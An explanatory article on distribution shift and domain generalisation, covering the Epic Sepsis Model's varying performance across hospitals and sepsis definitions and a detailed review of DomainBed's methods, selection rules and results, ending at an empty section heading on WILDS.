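# DomainBed, WILDS and the missing benchmark for health records: testing whether models generalise to new domains

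## Distribution shift, domains and patient records

People usually want a machine-learning model to work on data from outside its training set, such as data from another hospital, another camera or a later year, but it often works less well there. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Researchers have built shared test suites, or benchmarks, to measure how much this shift reduces accuracy. The two best known are DomainBed (2020) and WILDS (2020–21). DomainBed contains only images. WILDS covers more types of data, but its one clinical dataset consists of tissue slides. Neither includes patient records, although hospitals already run prediction models on those records around the clock.

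### The Epic Sepsis Model

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, suspect that the Epic Sepsis Model is the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the first version of the model in 2018. It computes a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

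In 2021 a team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh tested the sepsis model's scores on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case.

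By Singh's account, the move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Because the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing all changed at once, the two figures alone cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts.

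Later work gave better evidence that the hospital itself affects performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites came from a single study, in which the AUROC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at another.

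Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that this local tuning answers the problem of variation between sites. That may be right, but all four systems had tuned the model before they switched it on, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it would work at a hospital that had not tuned it. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

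### Domains, and which data a developer may use

Here x denotes the inputs, which are the contents of a patient's record, and y denotes the label, which is the outcome the model should predict. A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines domain d as a fixed distribution $P_d$ over data points, each made up of an input, a label and the name of its domain. A domain can be a single hospital, camera or year. A test is in-distribution (ID) if its cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one.

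Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the predictor f is on one example. The developer would like to minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution, but has only n examples from it, and so minimises the average over those:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

With data from several hospitals, ERM simply pools them. A hospital with 50,000 stays then counts ten times as much as one with 5,000, and nothing in the formula records which patient came from where. (Specialised training methods do use that information.)

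*Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model that fails at a new hospital. One hospital has a large neurology unit, many patients with Alzheimer's disease and a powerful 3-tesla brain scanner. A second has no such unit, fewer Alzheimer's patients and a common 1.5-tesla scanner. When their images are pooled, scanner type predicts the disease, so a model can lower its average loss by detecting traces of the scanner in the images. At a third hospital, with a 3-tesla scanner and no neurology unit, that model produces false positives.

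How hard the problem is depends on what the developer may know about that third hospital.

| Setting | Training data | Data from the hospital where the model will run |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled patients from several other hospitals | None |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled patients from other hospitals | Some, with or without labels |
| Subpopulation shift | Labelled patients from every hospital in the test | Already in the training set, in a different proportion |

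Koh and colleagues describe domain generalisation and subpopulation shift with one formula. The training distribution is a mixture of domains, $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and the test distribution is the same mixture with different weights, $q_d^{\text{test}}$. In domain generalisation, training and test share no domains, and the usual metric is average error on the unseen domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights change, and the usual metric is error on the worst domain. Real problems can fall in between, for example when a test hospital also supplies a few training patients.

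Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, point out that a developer with no data from the test domain (the empty cell in the table) has to assume that something stays the same between the old domains and the new one. Training methods differ in what they assume. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reserve the term domain adaptation for cases where the test-domain data has no labels.) The first Epic model, which used the same coefficients at every hospital, was a case of domain generalisation. The second is domain adaptation with labels, which is an easier task, and its better scores are not evidence that a model can do without local data.

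### What changes and what stays the same

Suppose a model that predicts death in hospital is trained at one hospital and used at another with older patients. If an 80-year-old with given test results has the same risk at both, then only the mix of inputs, P(X), has changed, and the chance of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), is the same. This is called covariate shift. It does no harm if the model already predicts risk accurately for 80-year-olds, but it causes problems when the training data included few of them.

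Suppose instead that a larger share of patients die at the new hospital, but that those who die look just like those who died at the old one, and the survivors look just like the old hospital's survivors. P(Y) has changed but P(X|Y) has not. This is label shift; *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists prevalence shift and prior probability shift as other names for it. The right prediction for an individual patient still changes. Suppose a set of findings is four times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. By Bayes' rule, these findings multiply the odds of death by four. Where 5% of patients die, the odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, a risk of about 17%. Where 20% die, they go from 1:4 to 4:4, a risk of 50%.

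Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and label itself. A new definition of sepsis has this effect, since the same patient with the same record gets a different label. Dutta and colleagues came close to isolating it. They scored one model, the second Epic version, on the same 198,494 encounters under three definitions in official or scientific use:

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
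|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients were the same, so the definitions alone account for the spread of 0.09. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though its developers had trained it on Sepsis-3. Definitions could plausibly explain a fair part of the 2021 Michigan drop too, though that involved a different version of the model and a different pair of definitions.

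Concept shift is the hardest of these changes to guard against. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that a model needs new labelled examples to adapt to them. If each hospital in a benchmark defined sepsis differently, models would therefore score lower partly because of differences that no training method could overcome without new labelled examples.

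*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds of shift occur together more often than not. It gives the example of two datasets with different rules for including patients, which can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. In this case, the inputs and the outcome rate changed together.

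### AUROC and calibration

An example with six invented patients shows what AUROC measures and what it misses. Two die and four survive. The table's third column gives a model's predictions, and the fourth gives the same predictions halved.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of death | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 70% | 35% |
| B | survived | 50% | 25% |
| C | died | 40% | 20% |
| D | survived | 20% | 10% |
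| E | survived | 12% | 6% |
| F | survived | 8% | 4% |

There are eight ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. In every pair except C against B, the patient who died has the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Halving every prediction doesn't change their order, so the AUROC of the fourth column is also 0.875.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The risks in the third column add up to 200%, or two expected deaths, and two patients died. The halved risks add up to one. If a ward acts on any risk above 30%, it attends to both A and C in the first case and misses C in the second. (Matching totals are a weak test. With enough patients, researchers sort them into bands by predicted risk and check the death rate in each band.)

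Label shift, much like the halving, preserves the ranking but makes the probabilities inaccurate. In the small study *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, 53 of 157 participants (about 34%) had sepsis, whereas 5–15% is realistic among emergency patients with a suspected infection. The study concludes that its model needs complete recalibration before any clinical use. Dutta and colleagues likewise warn that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

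AUROC also does not give the number of false alarms, which depends partly on how common the condition is. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the second Epic model had an AUROC of 0.92 and 20% of its alerts were right. At Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was about three times as common, the AUROC was 0.85 but 26% of alerts were right. AUROC itself depends on the unit being scored. In Michigan, it was 0.82 per hospital stay and 0.72 when Wong and colleagues scored every prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many validations use only the patient-level figure.

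### What a patient record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is the data that a hospital or clinic stores on a patient. Some of it is static during a stay, such as age, sex and earlier diagnoses. In intensive care, staff and monitors add vital signs every hour or more often. Laboratory results arrive irregularly, because somebody has to order each test. The record also holds treatments, free-text notes, and codes for diagnoses and procedures. Codes partly serve billing, and Singh's complaint about them was that services and hospitals bill differently. Here are five hours from the record of an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with diabetes:

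| Hour | Heart rate (per minute) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 124 | – | – |
| 1 | 104 | 118 | – | – |
| 2 | 112 | 101 | 3.1 | – |
| 3 | 115 | – | – | started |
| 4 | 109 | 106 | 2.4 | continuing |

Much of such a table is empty, so the developer needs a rule for handling missing values. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air and left other missing values unfilled.

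A missing value can be informative. Doctors measure lactate, a substance in the blood, when they suspect sepsis, so the dash at hour 0 probably means that nobody suspected it yet. At hour 2 somebody did, and the existence of a result is a warning sign whatever its value. A model can score well by detecting that clinicians already suspect sepsis, which is of little use to them. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this problem in an evaluation of the first Epic model on 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

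The evidence for the second version is mixed. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but it did not fall when they used blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off. Wong and colleagues used the earliest of any of these orders and saw drops of only 0.01 to 0.03.

Testing habits also differ from place to place. *DeepJoint* (2022) attributes this to local practice, policy, insurance incentives and advances in medical knowledge. If one hospital measures lactate only on suspicion and another measures it in everyone at admission, the mere presence of a lactate result is a strong sign of trouble at the first hospital but no sign of it at the second. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this clinical presence shift. The patients and their risks stay the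 same, but staff record different things at different times. A model uses only the recorded data, so both the distribution of its inputs and their relation to the outcome change.

The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues differ in this way. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count therefore had no usable score beforehand. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Wong and colleagues attribute such differences to workflow, patient volume and access to a laboratory.

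## How DomainBed compares training methods

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty training methods for helping models generalise to new domains. They had tested these on different datasets, with different neural networks and different ways of tuning, and some had not reported how they tuned. A higher score could therefore come from a better method or from a bigger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed to run the methods under the same conditions. It includes datasets and software that trains the networks, selects the models and prints the result tables with a single command. Their main finding was that ERM, done carefully, did about as well as the methods designed for new domains.

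### The seven datasets

All seven datasets are image classification tasks, scored by accuracy, the percentage of images that a model classifies correctly. The first two are derived from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six rotation angles, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
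| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Four locations of automatic wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

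In six of DomainBed's seven datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not what they depict. For example, a dog may appear in a photo or a sketch. Terra Incognita is closest to the hospital problem, since the task stays the same and only the site changes. The art and cartoon domains are less like practical tasks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether these are the right datasets, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would just label some cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task.

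Colored MNIST is different in kind because the relation between image and label changes across domains, which is called concept shift. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the dataset in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. The digits form two classes, and a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that identifies every shape correctly is 75% accurate. Each digit also has one of two colours. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in the domain named +90%, 80% in +80%, and only 10% in −90%.

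Suppose red goes with class 1, and a red digit has a shape that indicates class 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its label is 1 is 75% in the +90% domain and about 4% in the −90% domain, so the most likely label for the same image is 1 in the first domain and 0 in the second.

When −90% is the unseen domain, colour gives the right label for 85% of the pooled training images and shape for only 75%, so ERM, which minimises average error, relies on colour. It should then be right 10% of the time in the unseen domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 10.0%. When either of the other two domains is unseen, the colour signals in the two training domains roughly cancel out, so ERM learns shapes and scores about 72%.

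### Five objectives and what each assumes

Let $R_d(f)$ be the average loss of the predictor f on training domain d, and let m be the number of training domains. The predictor is a network with two parts, $f = w \circ \varphi$. The featuriser φ turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier w predicts the label from them.

**ERM.** At every training step, DomainBed draws equally many images from each domain. A small domain therefore counts as much as a large one, which is not true of plain pooling:

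$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} R_d(f)$$

This is the right objective if the test images follow the same distribution as the training images.

**Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error on the worst training domain:

$$\min_f\ \max_d\ R_d(f)$$

DomainBed's version of Group DRO gradually shifts weight towards the domains with the highest loss. At every step, the program multiplies each domain's weight $q_d$ by $e^{\eta R_d}$, where $R_d$ is the domain's loss, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With the default η of 0.01, if one domain's loss stayed at 1.0 and another's at 0.5, the harder domain would have about 148 times the weight of the easier one after 1,000 steps. The method protects against any new mixture of the training domains, because the loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst domain, but it offers no such protection against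 a domain unlike all of them.

**CORAL** (correlation alignment) adds a penalty when features differ between domains. With $\mu_d$ as the mean of the features in domain d and $C_d$ as their covariance matrix, which records how features vary together, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\varphi)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

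**Domain-adversarial training (DANN)** pursues the same goal by means of a contest. A second network c tries to guess from the features which domain an image came from, with loss $L_{\text{dom}}$, while the featuriser learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{w,\varphi}\ \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\varphi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(c\circ\varphi)$$

CORAL and DANN both assume that good features have the same distribution, $P(\varphi(X))$, in every domain. This is doubtful for patients. If 5% die at one hospital and 20% at another, any feature that predicts death well must be distributed differently at the two, and both methods penalise that difference. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, matches the feature distributions separately within each class, which avoids this particular problem.

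**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** lets the distribution of features vary, but requires the same classifier to be the best one in every domain:

$$\min_{w,\varphi}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_d(w'\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

Here the assumption is that the relation of features to label, $P(Y\mid\varphi(X))$, stays the same. Colored MNIST is made for this method. Colour is evidence worth odds of 9 to 1 in the +90% domain and 4 to 1 in +80%, so no classifier based on colour is best in both. Shape is worth 3 to 1 everywhere. The constraint is too hard to enforce directly, so in practice developers multiply the network's output by a number s and penalise each domain in which moving s away from 1 would reduce the loss:

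$$\sum_d \left[R_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_d(s\cdot f)}{\partial s}\Big|_{s=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The other three of the nine methods in the 2020 release were MMD, which uses another measure of distance between feature distributions; Mixup, which trains on blends of images and labels from two domains; and MLDG, which trains the model to adapt from some training domains to others. The 2021 conference version added five more, including SagNet, which randomises image style, and RSC, which discards the most active features during training. By the last update in July 2024, the repository had grown to 32 methods and 11 datasets, according to ecosyste.ms' *DomainBed*, a catalogue entry with a copy of the project's own page. Two of the added datasets come from WILDS, including its set of tissue slides. Other researchers have adapted the code to patient records.

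### The protocol

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train on all the domains but one and test on the one left out, repeating this until each domain has been left out once. For each method and test domain, they try 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the step size or the penalty weight λ. They repeat the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, and report the mean and its standard error. Many earlier papers repeated only the final training run, which hides how much the results depend on luck in the hyperparameter search.

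Multiplying nine methods by 31 hidden domains, 20 combinations and three repetitions gives 16,740 networks, but the actual total was 45,900. Most of the difference probably comes from one of the selection rules below, which needs extra networks. The 2021 version required 58,000 networks.

For all datasets except the two digit sets, DomainBed uses ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photos. During training, DomainBed randomly crops, flips and recolours the images. It doesn't alter the digits, because rotating or recolouring them would expose the model to the changes it is being tested on.

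### Three ways to choose a model

Twenty combinations of settings produce twenty networks, and the developer must choose one. In ordinary machine learning, the developer chooses the network that does best on held-back data resembling the test data. No such data exist in domain generalisation, so DomainBed implements three rules for choosing. If the training domains are A, B and C and the hidden domain is D, one rule splits each of A, B and C 80 to 20, trains on the larger parts and uses the smaller parts to choose the network.

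| Rule | How it chooses | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Highest accuracy on the smaller parts of A, B and C | D resembles the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Trains each combination without A, without B and without C, averages accuracy on the domain left out, and retrains the winner on all three | All four are draws from one population of domains |
| Test-domain validation | Highest accuracy on the smaller part of D | None, since it uses labelled data from D |

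The leave-one-domain-out rule seems closest to the real problem, but it requires training many more networks, and it picks settings for networks trained on one fewer domain than the final network.

On Colored MNIST, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation favours settings under which training fails. Suppose the +90% domain is hidden, which leaves +80% and −90% for training. A network that learns colour from one of these gets only 10% or 20% accuracy on the other, while a network that learns nothing gets 50% on both. This probably explains why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recorded 50.0% for ERM on the +90% domain with this method, compared with 71.7% with training-domain validation.

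Test-domain validation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an oracle method, uses labels from the domain that is supposed to be unknown, so it is not a valid benchmark. A developer who had those labels could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still report the results as a rough guide to how much better selection might help, but they allow only one check against the test domain per combination of settings, at the end of training. The scores can still be too high because of that check, or too low because the restriction rules out stopping training at a good moment.

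They conclude that a training method without a rule for choosing its own settings is incomplete. This seems right. Each rule is itself a bet on how the hidden domain relates to the others, and the bet can contradict the method it serves. On Colored MNIST with −90% hidden, IRM aims for a network that ignores colour and is right 75% of the time. Training-domain validation prefers one that uses colour and is right 85% of the time, so it rejects the very network that IRM exists to find. (WILDS avoids part of the difficulty by supplying validation data from separate domains.)

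### PACS as an example

Both versions of the paper compare ERM with the best published result, using training-domain validation. For PACS the comparison changed within months:

| Hidden domain | ERM, 2020 | Best earlier result, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Best earlier result, 2021 (RSC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 88.1 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| Cartoons | 78.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Photos | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
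| Sketches | 79.1 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| Average | 85.7 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 87.8 |

The figure of 88.1 means a network trained on cartoons, photos and sketches classified 88.1% of the artworks correctly. In 2020 ERM led by 1.2 points on average. Nearly all of that lead came from art, and ERM trailed on cartoons.

By the 2021 version, RSC had been published with an average of 87.8 on PACS, so ERM no longer held the record there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then based their claim on the average over four datasets, where ERM scored 81.9 and the best competing scores on each dataset averaged 81.6. They also ran RSC under the same conditions as the other methods, and it scored 85.2 on PACS, slightly below ERM. So 2.6 points of its published score depended on something other than the method. We can't tell from the two scores whether the original tuning was generous or DomainBed's was poor.

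ERM's score on art also changed, from 88.1 to 84.7, although the standard error reported in 2020 was 0.1. The code may have changed between the two versions. Three repetitions are also very few for estimating a standard error, and differences of a point or two on a single domain are not very reliable.

### Results across the suite

These are the 2021 results for the five objectives above, with training-domain validation:

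| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | DANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 64.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 38.3 | 33.9 |
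| Average | 66.6 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |

The methods score almost the same on the two datasets of handwritten digits. On Rotated MNIST they are all nearly perfect, and on Colored MNIST they all rely on colour, which misleads them in the test domain. Much of the difference in average accuracy comes from DomainNet, where Group DRO and IRM score about seven points lower than ERM. Without DomainNet, IRM's average is within 0.3 points of ERM's.

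Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beats ERM by more than one point on average under any of the selection rules, and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. Their own table contains an exception to the first statement:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
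| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

With leave-one-domain-out selection, CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points on average. The gap is widest on Terra Incognita, where CORAL scores 46.3 and ERM 41.4, and is about three points on both Colored MNIST and Office-Home. CORAL also has the best average under every selection rule. The paper therefore advises practitioners to use either ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL.

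For ERM, changing the selection rule moves the average by up to 5.5 points, far more than switching from ERM to CORAL does. It can also change how the methods rank. In the 2020 results, IRM came eighth of nine with training-domain validation and second with test-domain validation, because its score on Colored MNIST rose from 51.8 to 70.2. In 2021 the score rose similarly, from 52.0 to 67.7, but a poor result on DomainNet cancelled out the gain in the average. IRM can evidently find the right solution to Colored MNIST, but the valid selection rules don't select it.

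Li and colleagues later addressed this problem directly. They train a network to extract the features of an image that help identify its domain once the label is known, which in Colored MNIST means colour. They then pair each training and validation image with one that has a similar colour and the opposite label, so that colour no longer predicts the label in either set. The method averaged 71.2% on Colored MNIST and got 69.7% on the −90% domain, close to the ceiling of 75%, without any data from the hidden domain. It needed a selection rule that matched its assumption, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had recommended.

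The size of the network mattered more than most choices of method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18, which several earlier papers had used, ERM's average accuracy fell by 3.7 points. That average includes two datasets of digits, which use neither network; on the other five, with the usual random changes to the images, the drop was 5.3 points. Bigger networks may therefore explain part of the apparent progress before 2020 and part of ERM's success against older results.

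### Methods that later beat ERM

The clearest improvements over DomainBed's ERM have come from better general training rather than from invariance between domains. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, start from the idea that two networks can have equally low training loss but differ in how fast the loss rises when their weights change a little. One sits in a narrow dip and the other in a wide basin. A new domain has a slightly different loss surface, so the network in the dip may end up with a high loss. To capture this they define a robust loss, the worst loss within a distance γ of the weights θ:

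$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\ R(\theta+\Delta)$$

They prove that the error in a new domain is at most this robust loss plus two other terms. One grows with the distance between the training and test distributions, and the other depends on the sample size. The proof assumes that labels follow the same rule in every domain, so it doesn't cover the kind of concept shift found in Colored MNIST.

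To reach the middle of a wide basin, SWAD averages the network's weights. It starts at step $t_s$, when the loss on validation data stops falling, ends at step $t_e$, when that loss has clearly begun to rise, and includes every step in between:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

SWAD averaged 66.9 on the five datasets other than the digits, compared with 63.3 for ERM in DomainBed and 64.5 for CORAL. Combining CORAL with SWAD raised the average to 67.3. SWAD uses the domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain into every batch, so nearly all of the gain over ERM came without any attempt to find what the domains have in common.

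Not every general technique improves accuracy on new domains. On PACS, Cha and colleagues found that CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, raised accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on the hidden domain from 85.3% to 83.8%. This is evidence against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that better in-distribution accuracy might be the main source of better out-of-distribution accuracy.

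*ERM++* (2023) showed that ERM itself could be improved. The method keeps ERM's objective but makes better use of the training data, chooses the final weights more carefully and regularises them. On the five datasets, it improved on standard ERM by over 5% and beat the best specialised methods of the time with less compute.

Larger pretraining has had the biggest effect. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports an average of 78.1 for CLIPood, a method for fine-tuning CLIP, which was pretrained on a huge number of captioned images. That is about 15 points above the ERM figure with ResNet-50. But CLIPood scored 84.7 on images that fitted well with what the network had learned in pretraining and only 57.1 on those that fitted poorly, so part of the high score may reflect pretraining data that already covered the test domains. On the poorly fitting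 images, specialised methods still beat ERM by up to 10%. The finding that nothing beats ERM is therefore specific to the networks and settings of 2020–21. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned that such negative claims hold only for the settings tested.

### Was the search fair?

The most obvious weakness in the protocol is that it gives every method the same search budget, which favours simpler methods. Twenty random combinations may be enough for ERM, which has only four settings to tune on the larger datasets (learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay). DANN has at least eight more, including the depth and width of its second network. For IRM, the search draws λ from a range that spans six powers of ten, so only three or four of the 20 draws fall within each power of ten.

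Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether a bigger search would help by running 100 combinations on PACS instead of 20, but they published the results only for ERM, the method least likely to need a bigger search. With training-domain validation, ERM's average score was 85.2 with 100 combinations and 85.5 with 20. With the other two selection rules, the bigger search raised ERM's score by 1.3 or 1.4 points.

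MMD's results on DomainNet show how a small search can produce an unreliable score. MMD scored 39.4 in 2020 and 23.4 in 2021, with a standard error of 9.5 in 2021. An error that large over three repetitions suggests that training broke down in at least one of them. The 2021 score is therefore very weak evidence of how good the method is, yet it lowers MMD's overall average by more than two points.

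The training time was also too short for the largest dataset. DomainBed's 5,000 steps take a network through DomainNet less than twice. When Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps, ERM rose from 40.9 to 44.0 with no other improvement, which put it above every specialised method in the 2021 results. This also affects how to read their own headline number. Against ERM as they retrained it, which averaged 64.2 over the five datasets, SWAD's lead is 2.7 points and not 3.6. (They used a smaller search space than DomainBed to save computing time, so even that comparison isn't quite the original protocol.)

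### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use the suite in a somewhat altered form. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with ResNet-50, training-domain validation, 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on each of the other datasets. Researchers have dropped both digit datasets. Rotated MNIST no longer distinguished the methods, but Colored MNIST was the only one of the seven datasets built around a change in the relation between image and label.

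Many comparisons still copy old baseline results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports the same 85.5 for ERM on PACS that DomainBed produced in 2021. Copying saves a lot of computing, but it can make comparisons misleading. If a paper trains a new method for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and compares it with the 2021 figure for ERM, about three points of any improvement may be due to the extra steps.

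Reruns do not always reproduce the old figures. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) trained ERM and CORAL again on two of the datasets:

| | ERM, 2021 | ERM, rerun | CORAL, 2021 | CORAL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 41.6 |

CORAL had been the best method in DomainBed's 2021 results, but its lead over ERM on Office-Home shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. On Terra Incognita, it went from 1.5 points ahead of ERM to 7.4 behind. Even the best method's modest advantage over ERM therefore looks unreliable.

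On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8 and CORAL at 83.5, and newer methods such as SAGM and GMoE at 86.4 and 87.3. Counting the reruns by Cha and colleagues, published ERM averages on PACS range from 83.8 to 85.7. If a new method claims a gain of one or two points over a baseline score copied from another paper, that gain is about as large as the spread in ERM's own published scores.

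Parts of the suite also leave little room for improvement. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its new method gained 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home over recent competitors. In an experiment that fine-tuned a whole ResNet-18 and held out the PACS photos for testing, however, the new method scored 95.0, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. The paper's explanation is that these photos resemble ImageNet, so the pretrained network is already near its limit and the choice of objective hardly matters. Terra Incognita, the dataset whose domains are most like hospitals, leaves much more room for improvement, since even SWAD classified only half of its images correctly.

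## How WILDS chooses datasets and measures performance drops

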